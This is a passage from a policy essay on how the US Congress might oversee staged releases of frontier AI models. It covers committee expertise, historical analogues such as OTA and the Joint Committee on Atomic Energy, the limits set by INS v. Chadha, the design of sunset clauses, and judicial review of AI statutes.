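| August 7 | OpenAI gives its warning | Summer recess |
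| August 10 | Some internal work is paused | House members ask for open hearings with AI chief executives |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates it critical | The FRONTIER Act is in committee |
| September 3 | First customers get access | The FRONTIER Act is in committee |
| September 17 | Released | Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December |

Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). Even on the schedule he hoped for, the House could not have voted sooner than 131 days after the bill was introduced, almost five times as long as Astra took. The Senate and the president would still have had to act, and many of the bill's duties would start a year after that.

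Congress can move faster when its leaders agree. The House passed the bill to force the sale or removal of TikTok eight days after its introduction in March 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it 42 days later. But those 50 days are still nearly twice Astra's 27, and members had already been arguing about TikTok for years.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the FRONTIER Act sets general rules, while OpenAI was deciding about one product. It shows that Congress cannot pass a law in response to each release, but almost nobody proposes that it should. The more serious objection is that legislators could not judge a release even if they could decide quickly.

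### Why members could not judge Astra

If a committee had been required to approve Astra, its members would have had to decide whether refusing 91.5 percent of forbidden requests was good enough, whether 20 browser flaws made a fair test and how much to discount the perfect score on the bait test. Very few could have done so without help. Recent Congresses have each had about ten engineers and a handful of scientists among their 535 members. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, is an exception. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, enrolled in a machine-learning program in his seventies.

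Members usually depend on aides for technical work, but few aides have technical training. In the 2010s, Travis Moore, a former House aide who founded the TechCongress fellowship, could find only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. His program has since placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices, though usually for about a year. Committees do most of the detailed work, but the House cut their staff from about 2,100 in 1993 to about 1,250 in 1995, and the number has never returned to its 1993 level.

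Some of the best evidence about a dangerous model is likely to be secret. Members of Congress can see classified information because they hold office, but their aides need clearances. In the House, a member's own office can generally have only two cleared aides, and those aides usually can't see the most closely held intelligence. A member might have to read a classified test report without help from the only aide who could understand it.

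Members also have little time for any one subject. When a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, other members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Rep. Min. Questions at the roundtable ranged from pornographic images made with AI to whether a model might refuse to help the military kill. Several committees also share jurisdiction over AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page cheat sheet, shows which ones. Saxena reports that the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill.

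Even a well-informed committee might have voted on outdated facts. On August 7, OpenAI did not know whether Astra was critical. By September 1, it knew and had strengthened its protections. If the committee had held a hearing in mid-August and voted in early September, it would have based its vote on the earlier safeguards.

All this is a strong argument against having Congress decide on individual models. More aides would help with the reading, but they would not get both chambers to vote within a month. The argument is much weaker against having Congress set what a developer must prove before moving to the next stage.

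### Writing the conditions in advance

Congress already oversees staged releases of drugs. In 1962 it required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, based on adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA then divided human trials into three phases, from a small group of people to a large one, and decides when a company has done enough testing. Legislators rarely intervene in decisions about individual products, though they did for saccharin.

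A statute on frontier models could require containment tests before employees use a model, and outside testing with the safeguards off before any customer does. Before general release, the safeguards would have to withstand a period of attack by independent testers. The statute could also treat any substantial loosening of the safeguards as a new stage. Legislators can understand and vote on these conditions without knowing how to run the tests.

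Legislators should avoid naming particular tests in a statute, because a law passed in July that relied on ExploitBench would have been out of date once Astra scored 100 percent on it. The statute could instead require tests that the developer has not trained on and let evaluators choose them.

The law also shouldn't depend on how a developer classifies its own model. OpenAI designated Astra as critical under a framework that OpenAI wrote. If that designation triggered a month of compulsory testing, the next developer would have a good reason to rate its model just below critical. An outside evaluator could classify the model instead, or the law could require the tests for every model above the statutory threshold.

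OpenAI also judged its own safeguards, and released Astra because it believed they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A statute could take that judgment away from the company, but an official would then have to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Officials may not be much better prepared, since CAISI has so few staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is also short of specialists. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would start a pilot program to bring in AI experts from national laboratories, universities and companies, ExecutiveGov reports. The shortage is a reason to spend money on expertise, whichever body Congress chooses to make the decision.

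### The experts Congress used to have

Congress had its own technical advisers for more than 20 years. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. By the end, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million. That is roughly $45 million in today's money, more than four times CAISI's current appropriation. OTA produced about 750 reports.

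Its work on missile defense shows what such an office can do. Ronald Reagan wanted weapons in space that could shoot down Soviet missiles, and in 1984 a physicist with security clearances, Ashton Carter, studied the idea for OTA. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defense was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA had other experts review it, then refused. Members of Congress thus had advice on secret technology from a source independent of the officials asking them for money.

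OTA would have been little help with Astra, however, because its major reports often took more than a year. Critics complained that some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. The new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to cut Congress's own spending. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office through an ordinary spending bill.

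The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over part of this work. Its science and technology team started in 2019 with 49 people and has grown to more than 100. The team covers subjects from vaccines to satellites, and a full technology assessment still commonly takes a year or more. GAO can demand records from federal agencies but has no general right to examine a private company's model. For GAO to check a release, Congress would have to give it that access by statute or have it review the agency's evidence.

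### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress went much further with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the technology to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to the same party.

The committee could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do, so the House and Senate usually received the same text from the same experts. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which meant telling members about important decisions while those decisions were still being made. From 1954, certain agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries couldn't take effect until the committee had had them for 30 days. Members served for many years and learned the subject,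 and the committee hired scientists and borrowed others from the weapons laboratories.

This expertise made a practical difference to safety. In December 1960, members of the committee visited NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American sentry. The military had accepted this danger, but Agnew knew that engineers at the Sandia laboratory were working on a coded lock that would stop anyone from arming a bomb without permission. The committee pressed the idea on the new president, John F. Kennedy, who in June 1962 ordered such locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

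The committee also held public hearings in 1957 on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which gave voters information that the commission had been slow to provide.

But the members came to want the industry to succeed. Several represented states with large nuclear laboratories or plants, and the committee pushed for more reactors and faster construction. It also promoted the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. When scientists questioned in the early 1970s whether emergency cooling systems would work, the committee was much less critical than it had been at the NATO bases. No other committee could take up the complaint because this one had almost sole control of the subject, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check what it was told.

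Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the same agency had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had overseen the commission, and divided its work among several other committees.

The atomic committee's history is strong evidence that legislators can learn a difficult and secret technology. It also shows the risk of relying on a few specialists who meet the same companies and officials for decades. An AI committee could reduce that risk by limiting how long members serve and leaving other committees free to investigate. But each limit would take away some of the experience and control that made the atomic committee effective.

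### A new committee for AI

Several senators want a new committee for AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee, two weeks after Ruben Gallego of Arizona made a similar request. Luján argued that task forces and working groups help members learn but can't build lasting expertise, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. After the election, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Democratic leader, suggesting a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with the technology (Hickenlooper, 2026).

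Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the two candidates for Senate majority leader, proposed creating a bipartisan joint committee and bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment. He said "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the "rushing stream" of AI risks (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). He lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted a joint committee, according to Lau and colleagues.

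Current and prospective committee chairs are less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labor, did not immediately endorse the plan.

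They are protecting their power, as are the incoming House chairs who are lobbying against a select panel, but they also have a reasonable argument. If the new committee can't send bills to the floor, it adds another round of hearings before the old committees begin. Luján promised that his committee would "complement, not displace" the others, and Hickenlooper's letter also describes a complement to existing committees. That makes the idea easier to pass but leaves out much of what made the atomic committee powerful. The most useful feature for Congress to copy is the duty to keep the committee fully and currently informed. That duty would take no jurisdiction from anyone, and Congress could impose it on both the agency and the developers.

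Earlier panels on AI give some reason to doubt that legislators can oversee staged releases. Working groups and new committees have produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In 2023 Schumer organized nine forums where senators heard from technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the press and public could not attend and that the Senate never released a full record. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, because few people outside the Senate understood what the senators were proposing. A committee that reviews classified test results will have to close some meetings, so it would need to hold its other hearings in public.

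The industry is also trying to influence the members who specialize in AI. House Democrats created a five-member commission in December 2025 to develop expertise in the subject. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the commission's members received outsized support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors. Even so, two of the five, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, have introduced bills for compulsory shutdown powers and compulsory reviews before release. The atomic committee's problem was less donations than members who believed in the technology, and an AI committee would probably attract believers too.

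### Why a committee cannot veto a release

The Constitution prevents Congress from giving the final decision to a committee, even a well-staffed one. Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation under a law that let either chamber of Congress cancel such suspensions. The House cancelled his in December 1975 by resolution, without debate or a recorded vote.

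In *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the House could not veto an executive decision by passing a resolution on its own. The resolution was a legislative act because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and be presented to the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the decision endangered nearly 200 other provisions. He thought Congress had to delegate so much that it needed such vetoes to keep some control over the results.

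The reasoning applies even more clearly to a committee, which is only part of one chamber or a small group from both. If an official approved a model and a committee then voted to keep it off the market, the vote would change the developer's rights in the same way. Congress also can't give the decision to GAO instead. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the head of GAO may not carry out the law, because Congress can remove him.

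The Court did accept laws that make the government report a decision to Congress and wait before it takes effect. For example, the president must notify Congress of most large arms sales 30 days in advance. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 Donald Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

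The waiting period still gives members some influence. In 1986 both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package, and the Senate then sustained his veto by one vote. A similar wait for AI models would let members persuade an official to change a plan, though they could seldom stop it.

A short wait would also be a fairly small burden on developers. If the law had required seven days between Astra's critical designation and its release to the first customers, OpenAI would have started the rollout on September 8 instead of September 3.

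### One release, with the work divided

Suppose Congress passes a statute with these conditions that lets a Commerce Department official decide about access and gives a joint committee the right to information. A hypothetical developer, Cedar, then finishes a model that is very good at hacking.

| Day | What happens | Who decides | What the committee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cedar's staff start using the model after containment tests | Cedar | Notice within three days |
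| 10 | Government evaluators begin testing it with the safeguards off | The statute requires it | Nothing yet |
| 31 | Forty vetted companies get access | The official | Written reasons and the classified test results |
| 75 | The official approves general access, after Cedar fixes a weakness that outside testers found | The official | The same, seven days before the approval takes effect |
| 82 | The public can use the model | The statute ends the wait | Reports of serious incidents |
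| 150 | Cedar asks to loosen a filter that blocks too much legitimate security work | The official | Evidence from the first 68 days of public use |

On day 76, one of the committee's cleared engineers reads the file and finds that the testers tested Cedar's repair only against the attack they had already discovered. A slightly altered attack might still work. The committee's chair can call the official that afternoon, hold a closed hearing or state publicly that the testing was too narrow. The official may order another week of tests. If the official refuses, general access begins on day 82 unless Congress passes a law in time.

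The evaluators could still use an emergency procedure if they found an imminent danger. The committee should stay out of that decision, because its members would act more slowly than the official and could not legally give the order.

Congress can oversee staged releases best after several have taken place. Suppose the official approved all nine applications in the first year, three of them against the evaluators' advice, and two of those three models were later involved in serious incidents. Nine cases are too few to prove the official careless, but they are enough to justify a hearing. Members don't need to understand the attacks to ask why the official overruled the evaluators. They could then amend the statute to require the official to publish a reason each time he or she overrules them, or to keep a model the evaluators oppose with selected customers for another month.

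## Sunset clauses: what should expire, when, and what happens if it does

Changing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A sunset clause shifts the burden to the law's supporters, who must find the votes to renew it before it expires. Sunset clauses have become more attractive for AI since *Slaughter*, because Congress might otherwise need to override a veto to take power back from a regulator whom the president controls. The danger is that a law can expire while most members still want it.

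### Four things that can expire

Congress can set an end date for a whole act, an agency's power to write rules, the preemption of state law or a single order.

| What expires | What changes the next day | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The whole act | Federal duties and powers end, and states can enforce their own laws again | Developers that found the federal duties costly, and states with laws of their own |
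| An agency's power to write rules | Existing rules stay in force, but nobody can update them | Developers whose newest models fall outside the old rules |
| The preemption of state law | Federal duties continue, and states can add to them | State officials and groups that want stricter rules |
| A single order | The developer can use or sell the model again | The developer and its customers |

Whoever gains from a lapse has a reason to block renewal. One senator can stop a bill from passing quickly by unanimous consent, and 41 can normally stop it altogether. If the Senate were still divided in 2030 as it will be in January 2027, the 44 Republicans could let an AI law expire against the wishes of 56 Democrats. If only preemption were expiring, developers would need 60 votes to keep it, and 41 senators who preferred California's law could let it lapse.

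An end date is easier to defend on an order than on a statute, because an official can renew an order without a vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way, with new findings required for each renewal. A 90-day limit is reasonable when a cabinet secretary decides on renewal, but it would be unworkable if Congress had to vote each time.

A general federal statute preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, unless that law provides otherwise. A developer that hid an incident in the law's final month could therefore still owe a fine, though it would have no federal duty to report later incidents.

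### Learning against lobbying

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, made the main modern case for end dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argues that legislators know least about a new danger when they first act on it, and that they may be overreacting to a recent disaster. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. Gersen thinks Congress should make laws on newly recognized risks temporary by default.

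A trial period can also win over doubters. In June the White House was skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A president might sign a three-year law that he would veto if it were permanent.

The argument from consent dates back to at least 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. Madison replied that this would set off violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old rules and people who wanted new ones.

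An invented example shows how much depends on what Congress learns. Suppose an AI law has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 points of good a year and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 points of harm. Congress looks ten years ahead and could not repeal a permanent law in that time.

| Kind of law (invented figures) | Average result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 20 |
| Three years, then a review that always tells a good law from a bad one | 48 |
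| The same, but a good law lapses by accident 30 percent of the time | 35 |
| Three years, a review that teaches nothing and a 30 percent chance of accidental lapse | 16 |

The law produces 6 points on average over the first three years. A perfect review then ends a bad law and keeps a good one, which adds 60 percent of 70 points, or 42. In that case, the temporary law does better than the permanent one unless a good law would lapse by accident more than two-thirds of the time. If the review provides no new information, any chance of an accidental lapse makes the permanent law better.

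Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, disputes Gersen's presumption in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), drawing largely on temporary tax breaks. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each extension required companies to lobby again and gave legislators another chance to earn their gratitude. Gersen's answer is that a lobby pays less for a benefit that lasts three years than for a permanent one, so the total it pays need not rise. That holds better for a company deciding whether to seek a new benefit than for one that has already built its business around an existing one.

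Uncertainty about renewal would probably do more damage to AI oversight than lobbying, because the bills rely on auditing firms that barely exist. Suppose it costs $12 million to set up such a firm, which then earns a profit of $4 million a year. Under a three-year act with audits from the second year, the firm earns $8 million before the act expires and loses money unless Congress renews it. Under a seven-year act, it earns $24 million. A short trial could fail because nobody invested enough to make it work, and Congress might conclude that auditing doesn't work.

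### What the AI proposals would end

The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is best known for displacing state laws for three years. That idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the end date applied to much more than preemption. The draft's text, on the website of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), sets the same three-year limit for four other provisions:

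- the section that establishes CAISI in law
- the Commerce Secretary's power to write rules on transparency
- the developers' transparency and incident-reporting duties
- the audits by IVOs

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes time limits on the duties and audits, but the official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions an end date only for preemption. Whistleblower protections would have been permanent.

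If the federal duties and the preemption of state law expired together, developers would escape the duties but become subject to state law again. Developers and safety groups would therefore each have something to lose, which makes a deal plausible. But developers would ask to renew only the preemption, while safety groups would want only the audits.

States might not regain much authority from a lapse. The draft barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but left alone rules on what happens from deployment onward. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not have overridden the Illinois transparency bill. A lapse would matter more to the states if courts read "development" broadly.

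The time limit on the Secretary's rulemaking power is in the transparency section, which expires on the same day, so the limit has no effect at first. But if Congress renewed the section and forgot to extend the limit, developers would have to obey rules that the Secretary could no longer update.

The sunset clause created a worse problem for auditors. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft protected licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but this protection was in the section that expired, and the clause did not preserve it for earlier audits. An IVO that checked a model in 2028 could therefore face a lawsuit over a disaster in 2031. A court might still honour the protection, but the federal statute that preserves penalties incurred under expired laws does not clearly cover immunities. Because of this uncertainty, insurers would charge IVOs more from the start.

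The July FRONTIER Act has no such end date. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the duties, the new Under Secretary's powers and the preemption clause continue indefinitely, and only emergency orders expire. The June draft drew substantial criticism over preemption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan announced on Capitol Releases that the sponsors had taken comments for seven weeks and narrowed the clause. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the change in another announcement on Capitol Releases.

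A state legislator might still have preferred the June version, because three years of broad preemption can do less damage than a permanent narrow ban. The July bill would also give Congress annual reports on safety incidents and the market for IVOs, but members could ignore them because the bill would not require a vote.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, included a sunset clause in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Energy Department run a compulsory testing program for advanced AI. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to write a detailed plan for a permanent federal framework, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. The department would also send Congress a detailed recommendation on oversight every year.

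This is closer to Gersen's idea than the June draft is, because the temporary program is partly meant to help Congress design the permanent one. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. The review also argues that compulsory disclosure with penalties is already regulation in practice and would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". If that is right, real oversight would end when the program expired, and developers would have a good reason to let that happen even if the department's plan was excellent.

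Aram Gavoor's proposal that any AI agency should need regular reauthorization could mean that only its authorization to spend money would expire, or that its legal powers would too. Congress often sets an end date only on the spending authorization. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's ran out in 2013, but the commission has kept operating because Congress still funds it and its legal powers never expired. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion in annual spending on programs with expired authorizations. An AI agency on these terms could keep operating if Congress didn't reauthorize it, but the deadline would hardly force anyone to review it.

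If the agency's powers themselves expired, members of Congress would have to take the deadline seriously. Congress can keep to a regular schedule when it cares enough. It has passed a defense authorization every year for more than 60 years, partly because members want to attach other provisions to it. An AI bill might need to be included in that legislation to pass as reliably.

### The record

| Law | End dates | What stopped | Whether review improved it |
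|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity information sharing, 2015 | September 30, 2025, then short extensions | Legal protection for sharing, from October 1 to November 12, 2025 | The short extensions kept the old text |
| Chemical-plant security, 2006 | Several, the last on July 27, 2023 | Compulsory inspections and checks on staff | Yes in 2014, little afterwards |
| Section 702 surveillance, 2008 | 2012, 2017, 2023 and April 2024, then April 2026 | Nothing up to the 2024 renewal | No in 2012, partly in 2018 and 2024 |
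| Internet tax moratorium, 1998 | Three years at first, permanent since February 2016 | The ban on new taxes, for five weeks in 2001 and 13 months from November 2003 | Congress updated the definition of internet access |

Both parties and most of the industry wanted to renew the 2015 law, which shields companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. But it was set to expire at the end of the federal budget year, so it lapsed as the government shut down and returned only with the spending bill that reopened the government. Companies could still share warnings in the meantime, though their lawyers had more reason to hesitate. Few public figures show how much sharing fell.

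In September 2025, a House committee had approved an updated version of the law with a ten-year term. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the responsible Senate committee, resisted a long renewal because he wanted limits on CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accused of encouraging censorship. The agency did not exist when Congress passed the law. The June AI draft would have extended the law to 2035, but in November 2026 the law was again within weeks of expiring.

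The chemical program required about 3,200 high-risk plants to protect their chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senate leaders then tried to pass the extension without a full debate, which needs every senator's consent, and Paul refused. He wanted the Senate to also take up his bill on duplicate programs.

Before the lapse, inspectors visited about 160 plants a month and found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. At that rate, the lapse prevented about 1,900 inspections in its first year. The government also stopped checking about 9,000 names a month against its terrorist watchlist and could offer plants only voluntary help. More than two years after the lapse, Congress had not restored the program. Congress had handled the 2014 renewal better, creating a faster approval route for lower-risk plants, protecting whistleblowers, and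 renewing the program for four years instead of passing another short extension.

Section 702 is the best evidence that an end date can improve a law. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, and the FBI can search the results for information about Americans. Congress renewed it without changes in December 2012, about six months before Edward Snowden revealed how much the government was collecting. Most members had learned little by the deadline because the relevant facts were secret.

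By 2018 Congress knew much more, and it required a court order before the FBI could read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal investigations. In 2024 it restricted the searches further, but a proposal to require a warrant for most of them failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The FBI reported 57,094 searches about Americans in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 in the year after. It had been tightening its own procedures since 2021, so the new law accounts for only part of the drop. The 2024 renewal also expanded the kinds of companies that must cooperate.

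Critics of section 702 had bargaining power because the intelligence agencies badly wanted the law renewed. The chemical program protected people who mostly did not know it existed. If this difference explains the results, Congress should put end dates on provisions that powerful groups want to keep, such as preemption. An end date on safety duties would give developers the bargaining power.

The internet tax moratorium shows the risk of relying on this. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, the same period as in the June AI draft. A commission was supposed to recommend what should come next, but it could not reach the two-thirds majority required for formal recommendations. Congress renewed the ban repeatedly, internet companies came to depend on it, and states never gathered the votes to end it for good. It became permanent a little over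 17 years after it was first passed. States with their own AI laws could fear the same result.

Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that made agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. In a survey published in 1990, Richard Kearney found that about a dozen of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took a lot of work and ended few agencies. The reviews also seem to have little effect against organized interests. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states reviewed their licensing boards during that time.

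Texas has had more success, probably because it pays for a permanent staff. Its Sunset Advisory Commission normally reviews an agency every 12 years and sends the legislature a bill with specific changes. The state has abolished more than 90 agencies this way, though it merged over half of them into other agencies.

Texas also shows how politicians can exploit a deadline. In 2017 the state medical board needed a routine bill to stay in existence, and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick used that bill as leverage for property-tax cuts and restrictions on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session. The legislature saved the board, and the bathroom restrictions failed.

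### What Congress would know after three years

Suppose the president signs a three-year AI act on March 1, 2027. The regulator has 180 days to write its rules, and the five largest developers begin their first audits after a year. Each audit takes six months, and the next starts as soon as it ends. A committee begins drafting the renewal nine months before the act expires. The last column shows what happens if the rules, and everything that depends on them, are a year late.

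| Date | On schedule | Rules a year late |
|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2027 | Rules finished | No rules |
| March 1, 2028 | First audits begin | No licensed auditors |
| September 2028 | 5 reports | Rules just finished |
| March 2029 | 10 reports | First audits begin |
| June 2029, drafting begins | 10 reports | No reports |
| September 2029 | 15 reports | 5 reports |
| March 1, 2030 | The act expires | The act expires |

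Even if the regulator kept to its schedule, the committee would start with only ten reports, half of them from the developers' first attempt to comply. Those would describe new offices and unfinished procedures more than settled practice. If the regulator were a year late, the committee would start with no reports, and the full Congress would have only five when it voted.

The June draft made such a delay quite likely. It required developers to hire a licensed IVO within a year but set no deadline for the licensing rules. The director of CAISI would have had to start sending Congress recommendations on January 1, 2028, two months before the first audits in this example.

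Counting disasters would not help the committee much either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year if the law does nothing and 1 percent if it works. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is then about 96 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second. A member who initially thought the two cases equally likely would, after two such years, put the chance that the law worked at 50.5 percent. Congress would have to use measures based on more frequent events, such as how many weaknesses auditors found, how many the developers fixed and how quickly companies reported incidents that caused no harm.

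Other problems with a law could show up sooner. Three years might be enough to discover that audits cost ten times the estimate, or that developers were training models just below the threshold. A short trial can more easily show that a rule is unworkable than that it prevents catastrophes.

### Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest remedy is a longer term. If the act lasted seven years and the schedule stayed the same, the committee would have 50 reports when it began drafting. New auditing firms would also have time to recover their costs. But a training threshold may be obsolete after two years, so a longer term works best if the regulator can update such details.

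If preemption expired two years before the federal duties, developers would have to ask Congress to renew it while those duties were still in force, and members could ask for improvements in return. If the duties expired first, developers would have two years without either federal rules or strict state ones, and little reason to bargain. The June draft avoided that mistake by ending everything at once, but Congress would then have to replace the whole system by a single date.

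Congress learns more from a deadline when someone has to report on the law well before the vote. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published a long study of section 702 in September 2023, seven months before Congress renewed it. In January 2025 Donald Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum as the next deadline approached. An AI statute could assign the evaluation to GAO and give it the right to see unredacted audits. The report should be due about a year before the law expires and should specify what data developers had to collect from the start.

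**Guaranteed votes.** Congress can guarantee a vote on renewal that committee chairs cannot block and senators cannot filibuster. In 2003 it banned imports from Burma for one year, made the ban renewable annually, and gave the renewal resolution a fast route to the floor. Congress renewed the ban every year through 2012, then deliberately let it lapse in 2013 after Burma's military rulers had begun to share power. The chemical program's lapse was not deliberate, and given the House vote, a similar procedure would probably have prevented it.

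A guaranteed fast vote usually doesn't allow amendments, so it is better suited to extending the existing law than to improving it. The president can also veto the renewal, and either chamber can change its own procedures. It would make sense to give the committee an earlier deadline to propose a revised law, and to use the fast vote for a plain extension only if the revision failed.

A statute can also include a fallback rule that takes effect if Congress doesn't act before the deadline. When a farm bill expires, some subsidies return to a formula from 1949, which in 2013 would have made the government buy milk at roughly twice the market price. Congress has always avoided that result, but often by extending the old farm bill for a year. A harsh fallback can therefore force members to act without getting them to reconsider the law.

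A milder fallback can prevent damage. Under section 702, surveillance that a court has already approved can continue for up to a year after the law expires. The 2015 cybersecurity law keeps its protections for information that companies shared before the end date. For AI, existing safety duties and rules could continue after the deadline while the regulator lost the power to write new ones, and auditors could keep their legal protection for past work. Developers would not escape the duties by blocking renewal, but those whose models fell outside the old rules would still gain from a freeze.

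Preemption, by contrast, should expire unless Congress renews it. States would then recover their powers, and to prevent that, developers would have to persuade Congress that the federal rules were good enough to replace state ones. Developers would need advance notice of the expiration date, since preparing to comply with several state laws again could take months. The date should not be September 30, when a fight over the federal budget can cause an unrelated law to lapse.

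## What courts would review, and how quickly

A developer can challenge an AI law in court the day after the president signs it, even if the law has a seven-year sunset clause and Congress might not revisit it until then. The questions the judge considers depend on whether the developer is challenging the statute, an agency rule issued under it, or an order against one company. Congress can influence how long the case takes and whether the developer has to comply in the meantime.

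### Attacking the statute

The 2024 TikTok law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it by January 19, 2025 or lose access to American app stores and hosting. Congress sent all challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. TikTok sued on May 7, 2024, and the appeals court upheld the law on December 6. The Supreme Court also upheld it, in *TikTok v. Garland*, on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. The case took 255 days, including 42 between the appeals court's ruling and the Supreme Court's.

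The courts could finish their review in time because the law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok. A frontier-model statute whose duties start after a year would give courts a similar amount of time. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start immediately, so laboratories would have to stop work while the courts considered a challenge.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the TikTok law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, and that aim didn't depend on what anyone said on the app.

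An American AI developer could argue that its case is different, because no foreign adversary controls it and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. Its chances would depend on which duty it challenged. A duty to guard a model's weights or keep a shutdown switch regulates conduct, but a judge might apply strict scrutiny to a duty to make a model refuse questions about pathogens, because that duty depends on content. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. Preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, but a rule that also blocked ordinary biology lessons could fail. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

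Duties to publish carry a different risk, because courts may treat them as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because it probably forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A count of security incidents is close to plain fact, but a company's estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like an opinion. Congress might lower the risk by having developers send such estimates to a regulator without publishing them.

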